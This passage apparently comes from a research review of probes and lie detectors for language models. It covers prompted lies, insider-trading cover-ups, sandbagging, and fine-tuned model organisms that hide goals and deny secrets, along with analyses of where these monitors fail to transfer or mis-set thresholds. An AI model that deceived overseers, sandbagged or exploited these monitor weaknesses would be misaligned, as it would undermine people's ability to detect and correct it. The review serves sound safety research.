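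Haller and colleagues conclude that the representation of truth is fragile. The data fit that conclusion, but their probes used only each statement's final token, and Orgad and colleagues' results show that the choice of token can matter a lot. Machine translation could also have changed whether some statements were true. The decline in probe performance varied widely between models. It was almost zero in Gemma-3 4B and steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. The typos probably matter little for misleading outputs, which tend to be fluent. The translation results are more worrying because translation weakened the probes without making the text less predictable.

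### New models

A detector can also fail because it depends on one model's activations. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) describes two detectors, the teacher and the student, that look for the faulty step in a chain of reasoning. The researchers trained each on one of three models and tested it on all three.

| Detector | AUROC on the model it was trained on | AUROC on the other models |
|---|---|---|
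| Teacher | 0.901–0.917 | 0.901–0.917 |
| Student | 0.935–0.939 | 0.334–0.585 |

The student was slightly better than the teacher on the original model but useless on the others, and in some pairings it rated faulty steps as less likely to be wrong than sound ones. A developer who tested only on the original model would have chosen the student. The teacher did find the errors in the other models, so the student's failure doesn't mean that those errors were undetectable.

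*Grounding Probes* (2026) trains its probe on the activations of an observer, a second model that reads the finished response, instead of the activations of the model that wrote it. The same probe can then score text from any generator, including models whose weights are private. Its AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the researchers compared responses of similar length, so the probe wasn't mainly measuring length.

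This detector reads the observer's activations, so it doesn't require the writer to represent its own error. That makes it closer to a judge than to a lie detector. It could in principle catch a bug that the writer overlooked, as long as the observer's activations reflect the bug. But with a fixed threshold, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on two generators that hallucinated in roughly 10% of responses, compared with 0.763 overall. Flagging every response from those generators would give an F1 of 0.18, so the probe was still useful there, but far less so than you would expect from its AUROC.

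### Question difficulty

A probe can also predict errors without any information about the answer. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a question is hard will get an AUROC of 0.90. On a task where all the questions are equally hard, its AUROC will drop to 0.5. Its builders might then wrongly conclude that the new task has a different error signal.

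The table for Mistral suggests that this happens to some extent. On film reviews, the probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, compared with 0.97 at the exact answer. On Winobias, it was 0.82 at the end of the question. Models often get Winobias questions wrong when the correct profession goes against a gender stereotype, so a probe might do fairly well just by recognising such sentences.

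Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) studied probes of this kind in *No Answer Needed*. They ran six models on trivia questions and recorded the activation at the last token of each question. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for wrongly answered questions from the average for correctly answered ones, and applied the resulting direction to other datasets without retraining.

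As a control, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers could learn which topics and phrasings are difficult, but had no access to the activations of the model that would answer. On trivia, the best of them slightly outperformed the probe. On the other datasets except one, the probe did better than every baseline:

| New dataset | Gain in AUROC over the best baseline |
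|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.05–0.18 |
| The birth year of a notable person | 0.10–0.22 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.04–0.15 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.28–0.39 |
| GSM8K (word problems with several steps) | Probe near chance |

So the probe used information about what the model knows, beyond what makes a question hard in general. But it measures how hard the question is for that model and, like the sleeper-agent probe, can't distinguish a buggy attempt from a correct one.

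The probe worked on simple sums, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain its failure on GSM8K. The model may make its mistakes while working through the steps, after the probe has taken its reading, or difficulty in word problems may have its own direction. Orgad and colleagues provide some support for the second explanation, since their question-only probes reached 0.72 to 0.83 on a different set of word problems when trained on that set. More trivia wouldn't have helped, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that training on 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as training on 48,540, and that performance on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training set size.

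### Right and wrong answers to the same question

To rule out difficulty, researchers can compare answers to one question. If $C_q$ is the set of correct answers to question $q$, $W_q$ the set of wrong ones, and $s$ a score that should be higher for correct answers, then

$$A_q = \frac{1}{|C_q|\,|W_q|}\sum_{c \in C_q}\sum_{w \in W_q}\mathbf{1}[s(c) > s(w)]$$

is an AUROC within that question, with ties counting as one half. A question-only probe always gets 0.5. Jiang and colleagues used the same idea when they averaged over individual programming problems.

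Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to select one. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered Caerleon, which is wrong, 29 times and Blaenavon, which is right, once. Selecting answers with the probe raised accuracy on trivia, Winobias and word problems, with gains of 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the correct answer. The activations must therefore carry information about the particular answer as well as the question.

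Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, similarly asked whether models encode more facts than they express. They ranked correct and incorrect answers to the same question using a score based on either the model's token probabilities or its internal computations. *Inside-Out* reports an average gap of 40% in favour of the internal score across three models. In some cases the internal score ranked the answers perfectly even though the model never produced the correct one in 1,000 attempts.

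This is strong evidence that models can internally distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even when they would give the wrong one. But the probes were used on the same task they were trained for. Orgad and colleagues used a separate probe for each dataset, and the questions in *Inside-Out* all test factual recall.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Poor transfer has at least three possible explanations. Each task may have its own error signal, the probe may have learned to detect difficult questions instead of wrong answers, or the model may not represent its error on the new task. To help distinguish these, researchers could sample many answers to each question, keep the questions with both right and wrong answers, and compare a probe trained on the old task with one trained on the new task.

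| Explanation | New task's probe, across questions | New task's probe, within questions | Old task's probe, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error signals | High | High | Near 0.5 |
| The probe reads difficulty | High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
| The model doesn't represent the error | High only if difficulty varies | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |

The within-question scores would need to be compared with a baseline that uses token probabilities, because a model's less likely answers may also be its worse ones. The last two explanations can both be true. A model might represent that a programming problem is hard without representing that its solution fails on repeated numbers, and a probe could then learn only the problem's difficulty.

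A score near 0.5 also doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because the probe might have the wrong form. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tried to read the first digit of a model's answer to sums such as 652 + 185 from its activations. A linear probe failed at every layer, but a "circular" probe with few parameters, a logistic regression and a small neural network all did much better. The paper also looked for the true sum in the same activations, which directly tests whether a model that writes the wrong number also represents the right one.

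When a model has the right answer, a probe can sometimes find it even on questions harder than those the probe was trained on. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models had the knowledge, since they answered truthfully without the name. When the name was present, the best probe recovered 89% of the lost AUROC, and 75% on questions harder than any in its training data.

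For errors that arise from preference training, researchers could instead vary the information the model receives. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model usually had only the opening of a story. Researchers could give the same preference-trained model the opening in one condition and the relevant passage in another, and train a new probe in each. If within-question AUROC was above 0.5 only with the passage, the original detector probably failed because the model lacked the information, and no choice of training task would have made it work. If the probe worked with the opening alone, the model would have been representing something about its errors, and the search for a detector that transfers would be more promising.

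## Detectors trained on prompted lies: transfer across prompts, styles and model sizes

Training a correctness probe requires collecting wrong answers and knowing that they are wrong. Lie detectors are easier to train because researchers can instruct a model to lie. For example, a model told to be honest names Paris as the capital of France, while the same model told to lie names another city. The instruction also determines the label, so nobody has to grade the answers. Since both answers are to the same question, the detector can't use the question's subject to predict the label.

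Lies are harder to collect when the model isn't instructed to lie. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) put social pressure on a Qwen model to abandon facts it knew, and the model gave way on one of 27.

Labelling answers by their prompt records what the model was told to do, not what it did. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemma 3 models factual questions under honest and deceptive instructions. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. Probes on the 4B and 27B models (4 and 27 billion parameters) scored these failed lies as high as the successful ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. So the probes detected that the model was under a deceptive instruction, whether or not it then lied. Kumar notes that they could be detecting an intention to deceive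 or a simpler trace of the prompt.

A preference-trained model produces misleading outputs without being told to lie. A probe trained on prompted lies can help with these outputs only if it detects something that also occurs without that instruction.

### From instructed facts to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested whether such probes work in more realistic situations. They trained one probe on true facts under honest and dishonest instructions and another on short role-plays, using activations from layer 22 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. For the tests, Llama wrote its own responses in four scenarios. GPT-4o graded them as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, except in the sandbagging test (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming), where the model's stated reasoning determined the label. These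 are the results for the probe trained on facts:

| Test | What the model does | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Plays a person with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Trading report | Reports to its manager after trading on inside information | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Trading follow-up | Answers the manager's direct question about that information | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
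| Sandbagging | Follows an instruction to answer some questions wrongly | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

The two trading tests are the most informative, because no prompt in them tells the model to lie. The model lies in about a quarter of the runs, to cover up a trade it chose to make. The figure for the follow-up is less certain than the others because it rests on only 24 honest responses. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report a similar success with Llama playing the social deduction game *Among Us*. The prompts state only the rules and objectives, yet probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions still transferred well.

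Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold intended to flag 1% of Llama's answers to everyday Alpaca requests. When Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute corrected the calibration error described above, the true positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs in the table.

The threshold also failed when the team read the activations just two layers later. The probe then caught almost none of the deceptive responses in either trading test, although its scores still separated them from honest ones fairly well. The made-up detector whose scores all moved down by 4 failed in the same way.

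Honest responses in the test scenarios also scored much higher than everyday answers, and many exceeded the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the probe responds partly to whether a situation involves deception, as well as to whether the response is deceptive. A probe that responded only to the situation would catch every lie in the trading test and raise few false alarms on recipes and homework help, but it would also flag every honest response in the trading test. The high AUROCs within each test show that this probe also separates deceptive responses from honest ones, but its 1% false positive rate on everyday answers doesn't carry over to honest responses in the trading test.

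These lies were also usually easy to spot from the complete transcript, and the model's reasoning often included the plan to deceive. The team tried a fifth scenario, an audit of an AI agent, but left it out of the main results because they couldn't tell whether Llama's false statements were lies or confusion. It is similarly hard to tell which of the two explains most errors from preference-trained models.

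### Which instruction to train on

The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used one pair of instructions. To find out how much this choice matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

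The share of variance attributed to a factor depends on the range of options the researchers tried for it. They tried dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers on Gemma, so 70.6% isn't a general measure of how much prompts matter. The analysis also covers only AUROC, which measures ranking. A change of layer that barely affects the ranking can still make a fixed threshold fail, as it did in the trading tests.

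Natarajan and colleagues then compared three ways to choose a probe for ten deception datasets:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The original pair of instructions, for every dataset | 0.689 | |
| The best single probe on a small validation set, for every dataset | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gains from matching varied widely. When a prompt pressured Gemma into contradicting facts it knew, the original probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more suspicious than lies. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In a game where the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, the original probe already scored 0.984, and the best match added 0.001.

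The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers ran all the candidate probes on the labelled test data and kept the highest score for each dataset, which tends to include some luck. Someone monitoring new outputs doesn't have labels for choosing a probe this way. Suppose that probe A scores 0.90 on bluffs and 0.60 on concealment, while probe B scores 0.60 on bluffs and 0.90 on concealment. Choosing the better probe for each dataset after seeing the scores gives an average of 0.90, but using either probe throughout gives 0.75. To get 0.90 in practice, a developer would have to know which kind of deception to expect before scoring the output.

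Running all the probes at once doesn't avoid the problem. The set includes probes for 16 types of deception. If each one flags 1% of good outputs and their false alarms are independent, about 15% of good outputs will get at least one flag. Bringing the total back to 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06% of good outputs, so each would miss more lies.

The gain of 0.032 is closer to what a developer could expect. The researchers chose that probe using 150 labelled examples, which they kept out of the final test. The estimate is still slightly favourable, because the examples came from three of the ten test datasets.

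Matching the probe to the type of deception may still help a developer who is worried about one known type. Natarajan and colleagues knew the type in advance in their experiments on synthetic data, and the matched probe often outperformed the original. For preference-trained models, a probe for partial truths might work on the selective quotations about the aliens.

The upper limit of 0.797 applies only to choosing among these instructions. Probes trained on 80% of a test dataset and scored on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest answers from deceptive ones, although a probe trained on a dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks.

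### New writing styles and larger models

The same lie can also be written in different styles. Kumar trained probes on the last token of each answer in four Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On answers written in the usual style, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then tested them on honest and deceptive answers in eight other styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic.

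Detection got much worse, especially in larger models, and at 27B the probes did no better than chance. From this evidence alone, bigger models might seem to represent deception in a way that is harder to detect.

The problem was the training data. Kumar retrained the probes for the 4B and 27B models on ordinary answers plus the pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles. On the four styles still missing from the training data, the average AUROC was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Training on four styles therefore improved detection on four others, and the larger model no longer did worse. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models and likewise found that prompted lies became easier to detect as models became more capable.

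This is encouraging for detecting misleading outputs, because preference training changes style. A developer could add correct answers from the preference-trained model to the honest examples, so that the probe doesn't learn to treat an assertive, detailed answer as a lie. But the labels in Kumar's experiment still came from honest and deceptive instructions. The recovered scores show that a probe can detect the effect of such an instruction in an unfamiliar style, but not that it can detect a persuasive error when the model wasn't told to deceive.

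#### What the probes might be measuring

Kumar also tested four hypotheses about how a model represents deception. The linear hypothesis is that one direction in the activations indicates every kind of deception. The subspace hypothesis is that different kinds use different directions within a small set. The cone hypothesis is similar but one-sided, so the opposite of a deceptive direction doesn't indicate deception. The entropy hypothesis is that the probe only detects how uncertain the model is about the next token, rather than deception.

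The evidence is clearly against the entropy hypothesis. If it were right, the probe's scores should have had a correlation above 0.8 with the model's uncertainty, but the strongest correlation was 0.454. Removing the part of the scores that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

To test the linear hypothesis, Kumar reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A probe on the first component alone scored 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe on five components scored 0.91 to 0.99. Kumar takes this as decisive evidence against a single direction. But a logistic regression on the full activations also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. The first component's low score shows only that the direction of greatest variation isn't the one that best separates lies from honest answers.

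Transfer between datasets is a better test, because a direction for every kind of deception should work on all of them. Kumar used the factual questions, a set of role-plays, and a set based on MASK in which the model's statement contradicts its belief. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own dataset, but most did badly on the others:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC at 4B | AUROC at 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
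| Factual questions | Role-plays | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| Factual questions | Contradicted beliefs | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Role-plays | Factual questions | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role-plays | Contradicted beliefs | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Factual questions | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Role-plays | 0.488 | 0.502 |

The choice of layer doesn't explain these failures. At 12B and 27B, Kumar retrained each probe at the layer that worked best for the test dataset, and the scores fell slightly on average.

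Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions as models grow. This fits the scores near 0.5, which a probe would get if it detected something unrelated to the new labels, but it doesn't fit the score of 0.147. Reversing that probe's output would give 0.853, so it must be detecting something that separates the two classes, but in the wrong direction. The probe is likely detecting a property that accompanies lies in one dataset and honest answers in the other. Some of the apparent difference in how the model represents deception may therefore come from how researchers built the datasets.

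The other two hypotheses are still open. Five components work better than one, as the subspace hypothesis predicts, but a statistical test found no significant set of shared directions, even within a single dataset. Kumar's main findings include no conclusion about the cone hypothesis.

Discarding directions that matter only in the training data may improve transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that use only a small set of principal components. On three held-out datasets, they did nearly as well as probes trained on those datasets. If the components had to be chosen by their test scores, this result would be another upper limit. The paper also reports that a judge can help find useful components by reading the examples that score highest and lowest on each one.

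### A perfect score from one template

Nyoma reports perfect transfer between subjects. He gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 12 facts each from geography, science and history, trained a linear probe on honest answers and lies from one subject, and tested it on the other two. All six combinations gave an AUROC of 1.0.

But every lie followed the same kind of prompt, which invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the game. Compare an imaginary probe that detects only the game with one that detects only lies:

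| Prompt and answer | Score of the game probe | Score of the lie probe | In Nyoma's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, true answer | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Fiction game, false answer | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Fiction game, true answer | 1 | 0 | No |
| False answer without the game | 0 | 1 | No |

Both probes would get a perfect AUROC on the first two rows, so those rows can't be used to distinguish them. Replacing capitals with chemical symbols or historical dates doesn't help, because the game still accompanies every lie, and adding more facts wouldn't help for the same reason. To distinguish the probes, the researcher needs examples from the last two rows.

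Nyoma acknowledges this problem and suggests training on the fiction game and testing on a bluffing game, where the model invents its own lie. He also reports a harder test of a different probe, designed to work across model families. Its mean AUROC was 0.933 on new families, and 0.821 when the format of the lie changed as well. Some of the signal therefore seems to carry over to a new format, but less than the perfect scores suggest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' scores in the trading tests are slightly below 1.0 but are better evidence of transfer, because the test prompts looked nothing like the training prompts.

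### Broader training data

If narrow training data causes these failures, it should help to train on more varied lies, possibly ones the monitored model wrote itself instead of text supplied by researchers. Anthropic's alignment blog describes a test in which using the model's own lies wasn't enough for detection to transfer well. Open-weight models lied in 12 settings, and the researchers fine-tuned the same models to classify whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie seen in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 when the models were trained on half the kinds and tested on the others. Larger models often did better with no fine-tuning.

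*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, introduced and used a much larger dataset called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. The labels mark whether the model's last reply contains a statement that the model believes to be false, which is a narrower category than deception. In almost all the training data, the truth can be determined from the conversation or a well-known fact, so the same labels work for any competent model.

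| Source of the transcripts | Families | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets with an added follow-up question | 19 | 76% |
| Replies that various models wrote in games, under pressure or while playing a disreputable character | 5 | 18% |
| Other cases, such as misreported tool results and very long conversations | 4 | 6% |

The follow-up questions remove some of the shortcuts in earlier training sets. After an honest or false answer, the user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the transcript ends with "Yes" or "No".

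| First answer | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | True |
| Honest | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | True |

Neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label without the other. A probe that detected only a deceptive first answer would score at chance on these four cases. (The Did-You-Lie data label such a confession as a lie, because the target there is the earlier answer.)

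Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for length and the number of messages. Using a language model's verdicts as the standard, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Their probes range from linear ones to a small transformer that combines activations from many tokens and six layers.

#### Subtracting the scenario

At test time, the researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the conversation twice, once with each reply:

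$$c = s(\text{Yes}) - s(\text{No}).$$

If the model lied, "Yes" is the false reply and should get the higher score, so $c$ should be positive. Suppose the scores are 2 and −1, which gives $c = 3$. If a suspicious scenario adds 5 to both, they become 7 and 4, and $c$ is still 3. Subtracting the scores could therefore reduce the problem in the trading tests, where honest responses scored high because of their setting. The subtraction removes only what the two scores have in common, so it won't help if the scenario changes the probe's score for only one reply.

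#### Results on new kinds of falsehood

In tests with AI agents that pursued a hidden second task, the strongest probes generally did at least as well as language models that monitored the agents' visible actions. All types of probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones.

Another test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a hint towards a different answer and sampled until they had one response that followed the hint and one that didn't. They then removed the model's reasoning and asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The two responses in each pair are to the same question, so a probe can't succeed by recognising difficult questions. For Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the most complex probe was close to perfect.

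The probe had no clear advantage here over a much simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model itself gave to "Yes" and "No". It did have a clear advantage on some other models, including the smallest Qwen. The test may also measure something other than lying, because the answer key could change which answer the model believes is correct. The probe might then detect the key's influence on an answer that the model believes.

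The probes also detected false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. No prompt told these models to lie, so the probes transferred to falsehoods that came from training. The test included only answers that a judge rated above 90 or below 10 on a 100-point scale of deceptiveness. A monitor would also have to score the evasive answers in between, which are probably harder.

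#### More examples or more kinds

To test the effect of dataset size, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts. Detection in the agent tests was still improving at the largest size. But every smaller sample drew equally on all 28 families, so the experiment didn't test whether adding new families would help.

This result differs from earlier work summarised in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), where probes stopped improving after some amount of data but kept benefiting from new kinds of data. The FIBS families may each be varied enough that more examples still add something new. Researchers could measure the value of breadth by keeping the total number of transcripts fixed and varying the number of families.

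Only 5.5% of the dataset's transcripts contain reasoning, and most of its settings are artificial. FAR.AI's *SynthDeception* (November 2026) provides synthetic but more realistic scenarios in which AI agents work in several domains. FAR.AI uses it both to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes. Because it was built separately, the FIBS probes can't do well on it by relying on quirks found only in FIBS.

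Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading but true statements from what FIBS labels as falsehoods, and a larger dataset or a better probe would not change that. They also acknowledge that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. A FIBS probe, like a truth probe, would therefore miss a false claim about a bug that the model had overlooked.

Some of the same researchers have studied lie detectors during preference training. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues use a detector to send suspicious answers to trusted reviewers while raters label the data. Undetected deception fell from 34% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% with a 405-billion-parameter one. But the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the preference-training data. A developer would therefore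 need labelled lies that resemble the answers raters will see, including any kinds that appear only after training begins.

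## Detectors tested on models trained to conceal something

A detector can succeed on prompted lies by recognising the instruction to lie. To rule this out, researchers can fine-tune a model to keep a secret or pursue a hidden aim, then ask about it without prompting the model to lie. These models, called model organisms, are also closer to a case that worries many safety researchers, in which a capable model acquires a goal during training and hides it. Anthropic cites the search for hidden goals as an example of where honesty matters most, because people can't check the model's answers themselves.

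Without the instruction, though, researchers can't be sure the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green. It may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe the sky is green. Or it may have learned to write "green" after certain questions, with no belief involved. The output is the same in all three cases, and a careless test would label them all as lies. If half of the supposed lies in a test are of the last two kinds, a perfect lie detector won't flag them, and its balanced accuracy will be only 0.75.

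### Finding out what a model believes

Smith and colleagues argue that calling an output deceptive makes a claim about the model's beliefs and goals that the output alone can't settle. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to change what the owner believes. The equivalent test for a language model is to change the prompt in ways that should matter to a strategic liar and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

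However, a new prompt can also change the model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. With role-play prompts from the MASK benchmark, by contrast, the model almost always returned to its own identity when told it could stop role-playing. A false statement could therefore be sincere in the first case and role-play in the second, and neither would clearly be a lie.

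Smith and colleagues initially hoped that fine-tuning would solve this. Researchers can train a model on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true, and then assume it believes the claim. But this technique doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to check using the same methods as for any other model. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, asking it directly no longer works.

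Cooney and colleagues point out that the check is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A benchmark with verified beliefs can therefore contain only lies that at least one method can expose in at least one setting. Its scores may overstate how well detectors catch lies that no current method exposes.

Even lies that researchers elicit without special training are hard to label. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), the study of 12 lying settings described earlier, used a GPT-5 judge to review candidate lies with full information about how they arose, and about 25% of the labels changed. A detector trained on the original labels would have learned partly from examples of confusion rather than lying.

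### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) combined prompted and trained lies in one benchmark, Liars' Bench. The benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), which used it to test new detectors. Kretschmar and colleagues inferred a model's beliefs in much the same way as MASK, from consistent answers given without pressure to lie.

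| Dataset | What the model does | Source of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | States a falsehood on request | Prompt |
| Convincing game | Tries to convince someone of a falsehood | Prompt |
| Insider trading | Hides the inside information behind a trade | Situation in the prompt |
| Harm pressure, choice | Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | Situation in the prompt |
| Harm pressure, knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to such a question | Situation in the prompt |
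| Soft Trigger | Answers falsely when a trigger appears | Fine-tuning |
| Gender Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | Fine-tuning |

The benchmark's Mean Probe is trained on honest and dishonest instructions. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, probes of this kind had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of the seven datasets. The Mean Probe also ranked answers poorly. Its AUROC, averaged over the prompted datasets available for each model, was 0.682 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.570 on Mistral Small, 0.530 on Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.527 on Gemma 3 27B.

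Lies were hardest to detect in the knowledge reports. On Llama, the Mean Probe's AUROC for these was 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more suspicious than lies. A Follow-Up Probe, which reads the model's activation at a "No" after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", also failed. A judge, the best detector overall, failed too. When a model claims not to know something, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether it does. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded.

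Al Zami and colleagues trained an equivalent of the Mean Probe at Llama's middle layer, and its AUROC on the knowledge reports rose to 0.936. But at the usual threshold, the probe still flagged none of the 139 lies. The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because 125 of those lies deny knowledge, while most of the honest answers claim it. A rule that flags every denial gets an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

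Some of the labels in the other harm-pressure dataset are doubtful. Its questions come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of WMDP's answer keys are wrong or ambiguous. A checking model disagreed with the key for 34% of Llama's supposed lies and 13% of its supposedly honest answers. When the key is wrong, an answer that changed under pressure could be a correction rather than a lie. The label could still be right, though, because a model that believes an incorrect key can lie about it.

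### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing open-weight organisms and judged that none had good enough evidence of belief for their purpose. For some families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Cooney and colleagues therefore built new organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

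| Organism | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Animal Welfare | Dodges requests that could increase animal suffering, such as meat recipes |
| Contextual Optimism | Gives uncritical praise if the user seems to work at Anthropic |
| Hallucinates Citations | Invents plausible academic citations about AI safety |
| Self Promotion | Subtly presents itself as better than other models |
| Gender Secret, female and male | Tailors answers to a fixed belief about the user's gender |
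| Maths Sandbagger | Makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English only |

Seven types on two models would make 14 organisms, but one didn't lie consistently enough to be useful, which left 13. For each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it when asked. They had the base model answer about 2,000 questions under this prompt and used GPT-5.5 to lightly edit the answers. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited answers, including the reasoning.

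The resulting organisms write openly about their secrets in their reasoning. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the female Gender Secret organism wrote in its reasoning that the user is a woman and used feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the gender but should deny knowing, and then told the user that it had no such information.

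For their main belief check, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the models to write such reasoning, so a model might produce it without relying on it. As a second check, they gave some organisms tasks unlike those in training, where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. The Gender Secret organisms built on Qwen 3.5 used the planted gender in 60% of these tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 used it in 78%. The Maths Sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of disguised maths problems.

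For comparison, the male Gender Secret organism from Liars' Bench assumed a male user 49% of the time. This comparison favours the new organisms, because an assumption counted even if it appeared only in their reasoning, and the older ones wrote no reasoning. A larger limitation is that this second test covered only the Gender Secret and maths organisms. For the other seven of the 13, the only evidence of belief is the chain of thought.

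### Balanced accuracy fell more than ranking

The researchers then questioned each organism about its secret and about behaviours it didn't have. For example, they asked the Gender Secret organisms whether they knew the user's gender, which should produce a lie, and whether they knew the user's age, which should produce an honest denial. They again trained new detectors for each model. The figures are medians, and the prompted lies come from the same base models:

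| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed facts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

For the probe trained on instructed facts, balanced accuracy fell by 0.33 and AUROC by 0.16. Cooney and colleagues describe the falls in the two measures as similar, which fits the last row but not this probe. At its fixed threshold the probe looks almost useless, although it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. That threshold was set on answers to everyday requests, which have little in common with an interrogation about hidden behaviour.

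We can estimate how much a better threshold would help. If the scores of lies and honest answers both follow bell curves with the same spread, the best balanced accuracy for an AUROC of $A$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, and 0.62 allows about 0.59. By this rough estimate, a new threshold could raise the first probe from 0.52 to 0.68, but Did-You-Lie only from 0.65 to 0.68. Neither would get back to its result on prompted lies. So the threshold accounts for about half of the first probe's fall from 0.85, and a weaker signal for the rest.

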